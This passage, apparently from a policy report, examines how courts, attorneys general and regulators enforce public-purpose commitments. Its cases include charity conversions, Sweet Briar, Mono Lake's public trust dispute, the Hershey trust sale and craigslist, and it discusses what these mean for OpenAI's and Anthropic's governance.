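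CareFirst argued that it had to convert because it needed more capital than a nonprofit could raise. Its consultants had projected a shortfall of $830 million. Larsen's experts found that most of this was for buying other companies, and that CareFirst could pay for its other needs itself.

Larsen refused the conversion in March 2003. He found that the board had breached its duties by failing to recognize the company's nonprofit mission. According to a summary by the Maryland General Assembly, he also found that the auction had not produced a fair price and that the executives' bonuses broke the conversion law. It is therefore hard to know whether the board's failure to recognize the mission would have been enough for him to refuse a fairly priced deal without the bonuses.

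The legislature endorsed the refusal and passed a law removing ten board members. CareFirst is still a nonprofit. Its Delaware affiliate disagreed with the new law and negotiated to regain control of its own board.

Fried and Larsen could look at when each board had considered the mission, what alternatives it had studied, and who had paid its advisers, without having to measure how well the organization had pursued that mission before the deal. A reviewer can answer those questions from minutes and contracts even when a purpose is as vague as benefiting humanity. But both organizations had fairly concrete purposes, and a judge would have more trouble deciding whether a sale promoted a vague one.

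### Closures and changes of course

A charity may not need anyone's approval to close. The 2015 dispute over Sweet Briar College in Virginia began with that question. In March the women's college, which had about 530 students on campus, announced that it would close in August because of "insurmountable financial challenges", according to Virginia Business (2015). Ellen Bowyer, the county attorney, sued, arguing that the college was a trust and needed a court's approval. The college replied that it was a corporation and could make a business decision without a judge (The EDU Ledger's *Virginia Attorney General Announces Rescue Plan for Sweet Briar College*).

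The trial judge, James Updike, declined to stop the closure of Sweet Briar College because he thought the college could not be both a corporation and a trust. On June 9, 2015, the Virginia Supreme Court ruled that this was an error and sent the case back to him, according to AACRAO's *Virginia Supreme Court Orders Judge to Reconsider Sweet Briar Lawsuit* (2015).

The parties settled 11 days later, so no court decided whether Sweet Briar College could close. Alumnae provided $12 million for the next academic year and the college's leaders left (Fox News' *Va. attorney general announces rescue plan for college*). The attorney general, who had mediated the talks, also agreed to release restrictions on $16 million of the college's money, according to The Bond Buyer's *Deal Approved to Keep Sweet Briar College Open*. He thus relaxed those terms to preserve the college's main purpose. The college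 stayed open and later cut its tuition by about a third.

Cooper Union, a college in New York City, gave every undergraduate a full-tuition scholarship for more than a century. In 2013, after borrowing $175 million, partly for a new building, it announced that new students would have to pay up to half of tuition starting in 2014. The college did not plan to close or sell anything, but a group of students, professors and alumni sued, and New York's attorney general investigated.

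The September 2015 settlement allowed Cooper Union to keep charging tuition but required it to create a committee to plan a return to free education. The college also accepted an independent financial monitor and added student and alumni representatives to its board. In 2018 the board adopted a ten-year plan to restore full-tuition scholarships, and in 2024 it made the final year free for the next four graduating classes. The settlement treated free tuition as a goal that the college had to work toward, and left the board to decide how quickly the college could afford to reach it.

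The Berkshire Museum in Massachusetts had collections of art, history and natural science. In July 2017 it announced that it would sell 40 works of art to build up its endowment and renovate its building, with more emphasis on science and history. The works included two paintings that Norman Rockwell had given the museum. Rockwell's sons and other opponents sued. A trial judge refused to stop the sale, but the attorney general persuaded an appeals judge to halt it days before the first auction.

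After investigating, the attorney general concluded that the museum needed the money. In April 2018 a justice of the state's highest court approved an agreement that let the museum raise up to $55 million. The more famous Rockwell, *Shuffleton's Barbershop*, had to go to another museum, and the Lucas Museum of Narrative Art in Los Angeles bought it. The Berkshire Museum stopped selling that November, after raising $53.25 million from 22 works. Critics who wanted the museum to keep its art failed to stop the sales, but the review kept one important painting on public view and left the museum with 18 of the 40 works.

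### Does review protect the money or the mission?

Consumer groups have criticized regulators for protecting a charity's money but not its mission. *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003), by Community Catalyst, an advocacy group that had advised opponents of the deal, observes that regulators in many other states had concentrated on the price and the use of the proceeds. The negotiations in California fit this description, since they were about how much Blue Cross owed to charity, and the state still lost a large nonprofit insurer.

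*Despite flood of new state laws on conversions* describes a study that found the conversion laws often failed to make the new foundations accountable to the public. In Kansas, the attorney general attached the new foundation to her own office, which local advocates feared would expose it to political influence. Colorado's governor sought the power to appoint a foundation's directors without consulting the community, and consumer groups had to negotiate for a role in nominating them.

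One reply is that the money from a conversion may do as much for public health as the old organization did. By 2001, conversions had created 139 foundations with combined assets of $15.3 billion, according to a survey cited by City Limits. An insurer that has already dropped its unprofitable customers may not be worth preserving as a nonprofit, and a foundation can pay for those customers' care.

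Research on patients and policyholders gives this reply some support. A study by Hall and Conover, summarized in Gray's *In This Issue* (2003), found little sign that Blue Cross conversions had made insurance less affordable or harder to get. The evidence on hospitals is less reassuring. Sloan's *Hospital Ownership Conversions* found no change in hospital deaths after a conversion to for-profit ownership, but more complications from pneumonia.

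Even strong evidence of this kind would not settle the legal question. The *Queen of Angels* court would not let a hospital become a group of clinics just because the clinics might do as much good. Such evidence matters more to an insurance commissioner who has to decide what is in the public interest. In 2002 the Kansas commissioner, Kathleen Sebelius, refused to let Anthem buy the state's Blue Cross insurer after consultants estimated that some customers would pay $248 million more in premiums over five years. A trial judge ruled that she had exceeded her authority, but the Kansas Supreme Court upheld her decision in 2003.

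The refusals in New York, Maryland and Kansas show that reviewers can consider more than the price. But in each case the organization could carry on without the deal. Two hospital groups were willing to run Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat, and CareFirst was financially sound. Sweet Briar survived because its alumnae found $12 million in a few months. When nobody will pay to continue the mission, a reviewer who refuses the deal may lose both the mission and the money the deal would have brought.

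## Public trusts over natural resources

Under the public trust doctrine, each American state owns its navigable waters and the land beneath them as trustee for its people, and may not simply give them away. The idea goes back to Roman law, which treated the air, running water, the sea and the seashore as common to everyone. In California, a court and a regulator used the doctrine to turn a very general duty to the public into a numerical standard that anyone can check.

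### The Chicago harbor

In 1869 the Illinois legislature gave the Illinois Central Railroad about 1,000 acres of land under Lake Michigan, along almost the whole Chicago waterfront. The legislature repealed the grant four years later, and the state then sued to settle who owned the harbor bed. In *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the legislature never had the power to deprive the state of the harbor bed and control of the water above it. The Court wrote that a state "can no more abdicate its trust" over such property than it can give up its power to keep the peace.

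The court worried that one legislature could otherwise stop every later one from protecting the public. It did allow smaller grants if the land was used to serve shipping, such as plots for wharves and docks, or if the public could lose the land without harm to its interest in the rest. It also thought the state might have to pay for improvements the railroad had made.

### Los Angeles and Mono Lake

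Mono Lake, near the eastern entrance to Yosemite National Park, is salty and has no outlet or fish, but its brine shrimp feed huge numbers of migrating birds. Most of its water used to come from five mountain streams. In 1940 California's water regulator gave Los Angeles a permit to take nearly all the flow of four of them, despite local protests that the lake would shrink. The regulator called this outcome "unfortunate" but believed it had to grant the permit because a statute ranked household use as the highest use of water.

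The California Supreme Court's *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983) describes what followed. Until 1970 the city took an average of about 57,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep), and the lake fell 1.1 feet a year. The city then completed a second aqueduct and took almost 100,000 acre-feet a year. By October 1979 the lake was 43 feet lower than before the diversions and had lost more than a quarter of its surface area. Coyotes could reach Negit Island, once the most popular nesting site for the lake's gulls, and in 1981 about 95% of the gull chicks that hatched at the lake died before maturity. Los Angeles blamed other causes, including warmer weather and human visitors. But even the city expected the lake to fall another 43 feet over the next 80 to 100 years.

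The National Audubon Society, which works to conserve birds, sued in 1979 along with other plaintiffs. They argued that the public trust was older than every water right and therefore limited all of them, which implied that much of California was using water unlawfully. Los Angeles argued that the state's licensing system had absorbed the doctrine, so anyone with a license could take the water forever, whatever happened to the lake. California's attorney general, who also opposed the plaintiffs, proposed that every public use of water count as a use protected by the trust.

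The court rejected all three positions. The attorney general's version would have let the state use the water for any public purpose, so the trust would have restricted nothing. The court had already held that the trust protects scenery and wildlife as well as navigation, commerce and fishing, but those uses are all connected to the particular lake, river or shore.

The court agreed with the plaintiffs that nobody can acquire a permanent right to take water in a way that harms the trust. But it would not apply the Chicago rule in full to flowing water, because California's cities and farms often depend on distant streams. The state may therefore license a diversion that damages a lake, but it must first consider the damage and must "protect public trust uses whenever feasible". After granting a license, it must keep supervising the diversion, and it may change its decision if knowledge or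 needs change.

The court could find fault with the 1940 permit without deciding how much water the lake needed, because no official had ever weighed the lake's needs against the city's. Fried's ruling on Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat likewise relied on what the board had failed to consider. The California court told the state to reconsider and added, "We do not dictate any particular allocation of water." Heydinger, writing during the dispute, thought the case had exposed many difficulties in applying the "whenever feasible" standard.

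### From a duty to a lake level

The diversions continued after the ruling until a county court halted them in 1989, according to a presentation by the State Water Board, the regulator's successor. The Board then held 43 days of hearings, in which the parties cross-examined expert witnesses on the effects of different lake levels and limits on the city. In September 1994 it issued Decision 1631, which set a target lake level of 6,392 feet above sea level.

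The target of 6,392 feet is a compromise, since the lake stood at 6,417 feet when the diversions began. According to the Mono Lake Committee's *State of the Lake* (2025), it was chosen because at that level the water would be less salty, cover much of the dry lakebed that produces toxic dust, and separate the gulls' nests from predators on shore. That level would also leave the lake's limestone towers visible and provide a reserve for droughts.

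Decision 1631 also limited what Los Angeles could take. The State Water Board's *Mono Lake Basin* page lists the limits that apply until the lake first reaches 6,391 feet:

| Lake level | Most that Los Angeles may take in a year |
|---|---|
| Below 6,377 feet | Nothing |
| 6,377 to 6,380 feet | 4,500 acre-feet |
| 6,380 to 6,391 feet | 16,000 acre-feet |

The Board thus turned the court's general duty into a target for the lake and a set of rules for the city. A target alone would not have been enough. In 1979 a joint state and federal study had recommended a level of 6,388 feet and a limit of 15,000 acre-feet a year, but the legislature did not enact the bill to carry this out. The Board, by contrast, had a legal duty to act and the power to amend the city's licenses.

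### The lake since 1994

Every April 1, staff from the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power (LADWP) and the Mono Lake Committee, which campaigns for the lake, read the lake's gauge together. The two organizations disagree about much else, but *April 1 Mono Lake level* (Mono Lake Committee, 2026) and an LADWP announcement (2026) both give the latest April reading as 6,382.75 feet.

| Date | Level in feet | Compared with the target |
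|---|---|---|
| 1941, when diversions began | 6,417 | 25 above |
| January 1982, the lowest point | 6,372 | 20 below |
| September 1994, when the Board set the target | 6,374.6 | 17.4 below |
| September 2020 | 6,381.5 | 10.5 below |
| April 2025 | 6,383.3 | 8.7 below |
| April 2026 | 6,382.75 | 9.25 below |
| June 2026 | 6,382.9 | 9.1 below |

The Board had expected the lake to reach the target by 2014. By June 2026, when the Mono Lake Committee (2026) published the last reading in the table, the lake had risen slightly less than halfway from its 1994 level to the target. The committee's *2026–2027 Mono Lake level forecast report* (2026) predicts that the lake will fall to 6,382.24 feet by April 2027, with Los Angeles planning to take the full 16,000 acre-feet.

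Los Angeles has kept to the limits, but the lake has failed to recover, according to *Mono Lake in a Changing Climate*, a study for the Board by Bass, Graves and colleagues, climate scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles. In their simulations, the city's diversions between 1994 and 2021 left the lake about 4 feet lower than it would otherwise have been, and climate change lowered it another 2.6 feet, mainly through faster evaporation. Without either, the lake would still have stood at only about 6,388 feet in 2021. The region had also had unusually little rain and snow, which the researchers attribute mostly to natural variation.

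The Board therefore set limits that were too generous for the climate that followed. Bass and colleagues estimate that under the present limits the lake is unlikely to reach 6,391 feet within 20 years and has about an even chance within 40. Ending the diversions would roughly double the chance of reaching that level within 20 years, as would letting Los Angeles take up to 4,500 acre-feet in dry and normal years and nothing in wet ones.

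Decision 1631 allowed for such a mistake by requiring a new hearing if the lake had not risen enough by 2014, a date later moved to 2020. Under the current term of LADWP's licenses, the Board "will hold a hearing" and decide whether further changes are appropriate, according to LADWP's letter to the Board (2026). The lake missed the second deadline too. In March 2026 the Board told its staff to prepare for a hearing on whether to change the limits (State Water Board, 2026). It held public workshops on the lake's salinity and birds in June, but its page on the lake still listed no hearing date in early December.

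In its letter, LADWP cited the "substantially improved condition" of the area and the city's need for a reliable water supply. The California Policy Center's *The Economics of Managing Mono Lake* also argues that the acute crisis is over, since the city no longer takes 80,000 to 100,000 acre-feet a year and Negit Island is now safe from predators. The Mono Lake Committee replies that the diverted water makes up only 1% to 3% of the city's supply.

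This history suggests that a target for an outcome is much weaker than a limit on conduct. The city has to obey the limits, but no one breaks a rule when the lake is below its target level. The target requires the Board to reconsider, but the Board is more than six years late in doing so. Voluntary promises seem to have been weaker still. In 2024 the mayor of Los Angeles directed LADWP to take only 4,500 acre-feet. According to the Mono Lake Committee, it took 11,000, which was well within its license.

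### A duty too broad to enforce

California's courts have continued to extend the public trust doctrine. In 2018 an appeals court held that it could cover groundwater pumping that harms a navigable river. The case concerned the Scott River, which sometimes ran dry because farmers were pumping groundwater nearby (League of Women Voters of California, 2026).

A much larger extension failed in federal court. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sued the federal government in Oregon in 2015. They argued that by promoting fossil fuels for decades while knowing the dangers, the government had violated their constitutional rights and its duty as trustee of the atmosphere and other shared resources. They asked the court to order the government to prepare and carry out a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and reduce the carbon dioxide already in the air.

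In January 2020 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the case dismissed by two votes to one. A plaintiff in federal court must show that they were injured, that the defendant helped cause the injury, and that the court can do something about it. The majority accepted that the young people had enough evidence on the first two points, but not on the third. Their own experts believed that ending the government's support for fossil fuels would not be enough without transforming the country's energy system. A judge would have had to decide whether the government's plan was good enough and then supervise it for decades, and the majority thought those decisions belonged to Congress and the president. The dissenting judge replied that courts had supervised school desegregation for many years, and that slowing climate change would be worth something even if no court could stop it.

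The plaintiffs then asked only for a declaration that the government was violating their rights. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered that claim dismissed too, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2025. Because the plaintiffs lost on standing, the courts never finally decided whether the federal government holds the atmosphere in trust. The trust claim would have been difficult anyway, because in 2012 the Supreme Court had described the public trust doctrine as a matter of state law.

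The duty in the Mono Lake case was also vague, but the remedy was manageable. The California court could refer the question to an expert regulator that already had the power to amend two licenses held by one city. The *Juliana* plaintiffs, by contrast, wanted a court to oversee national energy policy.

### How the doctrine differs from charity law

The public trust doctrine applies to particular natural resources, and it binds the state and anyone whose rights in the waters or shores come from the state. A promise to benefit the public is not enough on its own to bring a private organization under the doctrine, so a member of the public could not use the doctrine to sue OpenAI or Anthropic over their missions.

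Standing is also broader than in charity law. In *National Audubon*, Los Angeles argued that only the state or the federal government could sue. The California Supreme Court held that any member of the public could, whereas in most charity cases an ordinary citizen needs the attorney general's permission. The difference makes sense because the state had issued the permits under which Los Angeles was draining Mono Lake, and its attorney general was defending its powers in court. If only he had been allowed to sue, probably nobody would have. In a charity dispute, the attorney general is usually independent of the people accused of the breach.

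Courts also have more freedom to update a public trust than a charitable trust. As public attitudes changed, they added wildlife and scenery to the public trust's purposes without asking what any founder had intended. A similar change to a charitable trust may require cy pres.

Finally, charities have no equivalent of the State Water Board, which could hold hearings, set a target and rewrite the city's licenses without the city's consent. To impose similar requirements on a charity's mission, an attorney general normally needs a judge's order or the charity's consent, which OpenAI gave in 2025.

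## How often charity regulators act, and with what effect

Few charity regulators could hold hearings as long as the State Water Board's on Mono Lake, because most states have only a handful of people who oversee charities, and some have nobody who does it full time.

### Staff and cases

*State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic study of the state offices that oversee charities. Its data, collected in 2013 and 2014, show about 355 staff, including accountants, investigators and support staff, in 48 jurisdictions (states, territories and the District of Columbia). The United States had about a million charities, or roughly 2,800 for each staff member.

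| Full-time staff, or the part-time equivalent | Number of jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 15 |
| 1 to 2.9 | 10 |
| 3 to 4.9 | 7 |
| 5 to 9.9 | 7 |
| 10 or more | 9 |

Only 13 jurisdictions had a separate charities bureau in the attorney general's office. In another 14, the consumer protection division oversaw charities, and the same lawyer probably handled consumer cases too.

These figures are more than ten years old, and *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of nonprofits has kept growing. The IRS's *Service to taxpayers* page reports that the agency closed 145,202 applications for tax-exempt status in the 2025 fiscal year and approved 88.6% of them. That is almost 129,000 organizations, though not all of them are charities.

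In the survey, 98% of offices wrote to charities about violations, 88% negotiated settlements, 79% sought injunctions, and 53% obtained court orders to dissolve charities. These percentages count the offices that used each tool at least once, so an office that sought one injunction counts the same as one that sought fifty. Lott and colleagues did not ask how often offices used each tool, and only 49% of offices tracked enforcement actions in their own state, so a national count would be hard to compile.

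The researchers also interviewed officials at 39 offices about their most common enforcement work. Fundraising abuses came first, named by 62% of the offices, while governance and trust enforcement were each named by 36%. Trust enforcement comes closest to a dispute over purpose, since it includes making trustees follow the terms of a trust, but it also covers ordinary problems such as excessive fees.

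Even an accurate count of cases would be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that charities behave well, that fear of the attorney general deters misconduct, or that nobody reports breaches. Counting lawsuits also understates how much regulators do, because they often resolve minor violations privately to avoid publicity that could reduce a charity's donations.

A gradual departure from a charity's purpose is especially likely to go unreported, because it may have no obvious victim. Few attorney general's offices require charities to report a change in the purpose itself. Among 44 offices, 43% required notice of mergers, but only 14% required notice when a charity amended its founding document, as OpenAI's nonprofit did in 2020.

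It is unclear how much difference more staff would make. Lott and colleagues found that small offices were about as likely as large ones to use most enforcement tools, although large offices were more likely to bring criminal cases and seek repayment to the charity. However, a later analysis of the same survey, *Regulation of the Charitable Sector*, found a relationship between staffing and the range of enforcement and outreach. The Urban Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* reaches a similar conclusion about resources but warns that the data do not measure the strength or amount of enforcement.

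### Federal tax examinations

The IRS can also examine charities, as it did the Bishop Estate, but it now does so much less often. Fox Rothschild's *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026) gives the yearly percentage changes in examinations for a broad group that includes tax-exempt organizations, pension plans and government bodies. Compounding these changes shows that examinations fell by about 60% over the eight years before fiscal year 2025. They then rose by 12.85% in 2025, but were still less than half the 2016 level. Examinations of the annual returns filed by charities and other exempt organizations fell by about half between 2016 and 2019 alone.

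The law firm Fox Rothschild links the recent increase to the federal administration's publicly announced objectives. The increase may therefore reflect a change in political priorities more than a change in how charities behave.

### Do stronger laws change how charities behave?

Researchers can't observe the breaches that a law deters, but they can compare charities in states with strict and lax laws. *Constraining Managers without Owners* (Desai and Yetman, 2006) makes this comparison using the tax returns of 9,324 public charities from 1987 to 2000 and 10,242 private foundations from 1994 to 2000. A private foundation gets its money from one person or a small group and mainly makes grants. The study excludes churches, schools and hospitals.

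States received one point for each of 11 laws that help officials detect misconduct, such as requirements to register, to have an audit, or to notify the attorney general of large asset sales, and one point for each of six laws that help officials prosecute it, such as one that lets directors sue. Tennessee had all 11 detection laws and Hawaii had none. Of the two states that oversee OpenAI, California had eight detection laws and all six prosecution laws, while Delaware had one detection law.

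Charities did behave somewhat differently where detection laws were stronger. Desai and Yetman estimated the effect of moving from a state at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th, a difference of two laws:

- Public charities devoted just over half a percent more of their spending to charitable work.
- The odds that a public charity spent at least as much on fundraising as it raised were about 37% lower, though only 6% of the sample did this anywhere.
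- Foundations paid out about 8% more relative to the legal minimum.

Officers' pay was also a smaller share of public charities' expenses in states with more detection laws. Prosecution laws mostly had no separate effect. Desai and Yetman suggest that charities want to avoid any legal confrontation, because even a false accusation can drive away donors.

The contrast between detection and prosecution may not be reliable, because it depends on how the laws are grouped. In an earlier version of their paper, Desai and Yetman grouped them differently and linked higher charitable spending to limits on distributing money to insiders, and lower pay to reporting requirements. In the abstract published in 2015, they credit laws for both detecting and punishing misconduct.

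A bigger problem is that states with strict laws may differ in other ways that affect charities. To address this, Desai and Yetman predicted each state's laws from its population, economic output and presidential vote, then used the predictions in place of the actual laws. They got similar results. But this method works only if those three factors affect charities solely through the laws, which is doubtful. For example, executives may earn more in richer states whatever the law requires.

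Their test of a single law is more convincing. They found that officers' pay tended to rise when a charity sold property or equipment, which could mean that managers were keeping some of the proceeds. This link was weaker in states where charities had to notify the attorney general of large asset sales. As a check, they repeated the test with cy pres laws, which should not affect the link, and found no effect. A duty to give notice may therefore deter some self-dealing even if the attorney general never sues.

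The study counted laws, not staff or lawsuits, so it cannot show whether more enforcement would help. It also relied on charities' own tax returns. Yetman and two other researchers had previously found that managers adjust their accounts to look more charitable to regulators, so part of the effect of strict laws may be on what charities report rather than what they do.

None of the spending measures shows whether a charity achieved its purpose. Desai and Yetman came closest to testing this when they asked whether human-services charities spent more when the local economy was weak. On average, the charities' spending instead rose and fell with the economy, though less so in states with stronger detection laws. Desai and Yetman call this test speculative.

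### The Hershey sale

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, built the town of Hershey, Pennsylvania, around his factory and founded a boarding school there for needy children. A charitable trust pays for the school. In mid-2002 the trust was worth about $5.8 billion, more than half of it in Hershey company stock. The trust owned about a third of the company's shares but controlled 77% of the votes.

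Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, give a day-by-day account of the trustees' attempt to sell. Relying on a single company was risky for the school, and in December 2001 the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, reportedly urged the trustees to diversify. The trust's deed gave them full power over its investments and did not require them to keep the company. They decided to sell the controlling stake. When the Wall Street Journal revealed the plan on July 25, 2002, the share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day.

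Many people in Hershey feared that a buyer would close the factories, so they held a rally and put up signs in protest. The school's alumni association asked Fisher to remove the trust's leaders. Fisher was the Republican candidate for governor that November, and both he and his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell, publicly opposed the sale. When the trustees refused to drop the sale, Fisher went to the local court that supervised the trust.

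Fisher conceded that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified but argued that it did not need to sell right away. More broadly, he argued that the public at large is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that injures the public. A former chief executive of the company testified that a buyer would cut jobs and might well start by closing the main plant in Hershey, which was almost a hundred years old.

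The trustees replied that the public benefits from a charitable trust when the trust achieves its purpose, and the deed named only the school. Their investment adviser testified that the trust's portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's or school's, but admitted that it had always produced enough income.

The judge issued a preliminary injunction on September 4, the day after the hearing. He found that a sale would probably lead to layoffs and that it seemed "excessive and unnecessary" for the trust's foreseeable needs. Legal experts told newspapers they expected an appeals court to reverse him.

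On September 17, the trustees met to consider the bids. Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, offered $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. The trustees' chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. After ten hours, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The appeals court upheld the injunction the next day by four votes to one, without deciding whether the sale was lawful. The share price fell from $73.81 to $65.00.

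In November, Fisher announced that ten trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Four new trustees from central Pennsylvania replaced them. Fisher had run television ads claiming he had saved more than 6,000 jobs, but he lost the election by almost ten percentage points. The following year he became a federal appeals judge.

### A town protected or a charity harmed?

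Klick and Sitkoff argue that Fisher harmed the charity he was supposed to protect. They estimated how Hershey's share price would have moved each day, given the movement of the whole market, and compared this with how it actually moved. News of the sale raised the price 25.5% more than expected, and its cancellation lowered the price almost 12% more than expected. They checked that such large movements were not due to chance by comparing them with movements on 600 randomly chosen days.

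The paper concludes that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. These figures are probably too high. The 25.5% measures the rise from the previous day's share price, but the paper multiplies it by the company's market value after the jump. Using the earlier value gives about $2.2 billion for all shareholders and $700 million for the trust.

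That is still a very large sum, but it is a missed gain rather than a loss, since the shares ended slightly above their price before the news. Part of the gain may also have come from buyers' willingness to overpay. Klick and Sitkoff reply that good trustees would have taken the money anyway. They acknowledge that one unusual case cannot show how much other charities lose.

The share price also does not show what the school would have done with the money. The trust's income already exceeded the school's costs, and the school had no more pupils at the start of 2005 than in 1963. Unless the trustees expanded the school, another $700 million might not have helped any children. But a collapse in the company's value could have hurt the pupils badly, and the judge's point about past income does not address that risk.

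People in Hershey saw the sale as a threat to their community. August Memmi, a local official, told Florida Trend's *Business Beat* that residents' parents and grandparents had worked for Milton Hershey, and that without the name the community would lose part of itself. Klick and Sitkoff note that their estimate of the trust's loss, $850 million, comes to about $67,000 per resident, and they doubt that the town gained as much. But they did not measure what residents would have lost in wages or property values. Stopping the sale also did not guarantee residents' jobs, since the company announced layoffs in 2007.

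Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* accepts that a trustee could reasonably have opposed the sale but calls the conduct of the attorney general and the courts outrageous. This criticism seems right under traditional charity law. The deed provided for a school, not for jobs in the town, and under *Queen of Angels* a charity cannot switch to another purpose just because that purpose is worthwhile. Klick and Sitkoff quote a draft in which the American Law Institute considers a thinly disguised version of the case and concludes that the school's board could sell.

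The legislature then changed the law in favor of the town. Under a statute signed in November 2002, the trustees of a Pennsylvania charitable trust must consider how their investment decisions affect the community. If the trust received a controlling stake in a company from its founder, the trustees must also notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling that stake. If the attorney general objects, the trustees have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary.

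Later bidders had to take the town into account. Mondelez, another food company, offered to move to Hershey and adopt the Hershey name, according to Just Food. The Hershey Trust Company, the trustee, still controlled the chocolate company when Hwang and Lund (2025) wrote about it.

Fisher's argument would be harder to refute if the charity had a broader purpose than running a school. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, is meant to benefit humanity, which includes Californians. If an attorney general opposed one of its decisions mainly because it threatened jobs in California, the board could not so easily reply that Californians were outside its purpose.

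### What attorneys general gain from acting

Supervising charities rarely wins votes for an elected attorney general. Klick and Sitkoff cite research finding that well-publicized, egregious cases lead to investigations but reviews of charities' annual reports do not. They also quote the law professor Evelyn Brody on attorneys general's ambitions to become governor. On this view, an attorney general has little reason to pursue an unpublicized breach at a little-known charity, but a strong reason to intervene when a decision popular with voters conflicts with a charity's purpose.

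Other scholars blame small budgets, but Klick and Sitkoff think more money would do little good because it would not change what an elected official gains from acting. They tentatively support giving some of the work to others, such as donors or a federal agency. But the Hershey case is better evidence of bad motives in a famous dispute than of what happens in ordinary cases. Fisher's office had enough resources to fight the case in two courts within a month. An office with less than one full-time employee might miss a serious breach even if its attorney general was public-spirited.

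A large review can also require expertise that even a well-staffed office lacks. The organization under review can pay for the experts, as OpenAI did in California.

Regulators also depend on charities for information. Their most important source is charities' financial filings, above all the federal tax return, Form 990. It covers finances, the pay of leading employees, deals with insiders, fundraising and some governance practices. Twenty-two states also require some charities to file independently audited accounts, but Lott and colleagues doubted that the smallest offices had the time or technology to review them. These documents can help an attorney general find an excessive salary or a suspicious property sale. They would not show that an AI developer had cut short a safety test, so the attorney general would probably need an employee or director to report it.

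## Benefit corporations and the duty to balance

Attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose, though they are short of staff and information. A benefit corporation has no public enforcer, so whether it pursues its stated benefit depends on its directors and, to a limited extent, its stockholders.

### Craigslist and the ordinary company

Supporters of the benefit corporation worried that directors of an ordinary company could not put a social mission ahead of profit. A dispute over the classified-ads website craigslist shows how far that worry was justified in Delaware.

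Craigslist had about 34 employees and ran nearly all its ads for free, charging only for job ads in some cities and apartment listings in New York. But it was a for-profit corporation, and in 2004 the auction company eBay paid $32 million for a 28.4% stake. The other owners were Craig Newmark, the founder, and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, who each received $8 million of eBay's payment.

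In 2007 eBay launched a rival site in the United States. Its agreement with the other two owners allowed this, though it then lost its veto over some of craigslist's decisions. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its shares, and it refused. On January 1, 2008, acting as directors, they took three steps against it:

- They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes it ruinously expensive for anyone to build up a large holding. It stopped eBay from buying more shares and from selling its stake as a single block.
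- They staggered the board's elections, so that eBay could no longer elect a director by itself.
- They offered new shares to any owner who gave craigslist the first chance to buy its existing shares. The two men accepted, eBay declined, and its stake fell to 24.9%.

eBay sued. Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, canceled the poison pill and the share offer but let the staggered board stand, because minority stockholders have no general right to a seat.

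Newmark and Buckmaster said they adopted the poison pill because they feared that after they died, their heirs would sell to eBay, which would abandon craigslist's public service and charge for more of the site. Courts give directors who adopt a poison pill less deference than the business judgment rule provides. The directors must show that they reasonably perceived a threat to the company and responded proportionately.

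Chandler found that the two men failed on both points. They made no serious attempt to prove that craigslist's reluctance to charge made it more profitable, and their real motive was to punish eBay for competing. The pill also had little to do with their stated goal, because they could preserve the site's character for as long as they controlled the company, whether or not eBay sold its shares. Chandler wrote that he admired their wish to serve communities, but that a for-profit company with outside investors was "not an appropriate vehicle for purely philanthropic ends".

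The ruling is narrower than that phrase suggests. Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more ads, and he accepted that courts will not question a rational judgment that higher wages or charitable gifts eventually benefit stockholders. Buckmaster had testified that craigslist's success depended on its community mission, and if eBay had challenged only the free ads, that explanation would probably have been enough. So directors of an ordinary company can do a good deal for people other than stockholders if they can give a business reason. They run into legal trouble when they admit they have no such reason, or when they use their powers against a stockholder who objects.

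### What the new laws were meant to change

Maryland passed the first benefit-corporation law in 2010, a few months before the craigslist ruling, and most states now have one. The laws make public benefit a legitimate aim in itself, so directors of benefit corporations don't have to justify every act that serves it as a way of making money.

The duty to balance matters most when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of a benefit corporation would have had to consider the effect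 on the public as well as the price.

The benefit corporation form might not have saved craigslist's poison pill. If craigslist's charter had committed it to free community advertising, Newmark and Buckmaster could have defended that policy openly. But Chandler would still have found that they were punishing a competitor and that the pill did not serve their goal.

### Delaware's statute

The Delaware General Assembly created the PBC in 2013 and made major changes to the law in 2020.

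Section 362 requires a benefit corporation to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. For an AI developer, the people affected could include workers its products replace and people harmed when someone misuses a model.

The statute does not rank the three interests or assign them weights. Directors may give the stated benefit less weight than profit in a particular decision. OpenAI Group has agreed to a stricter rule, under which only the mission counts on safety and security issues.

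Section 365 of the Delaware Code makes the balancing duty hard to enforce. A director's decision satisfies the duty if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

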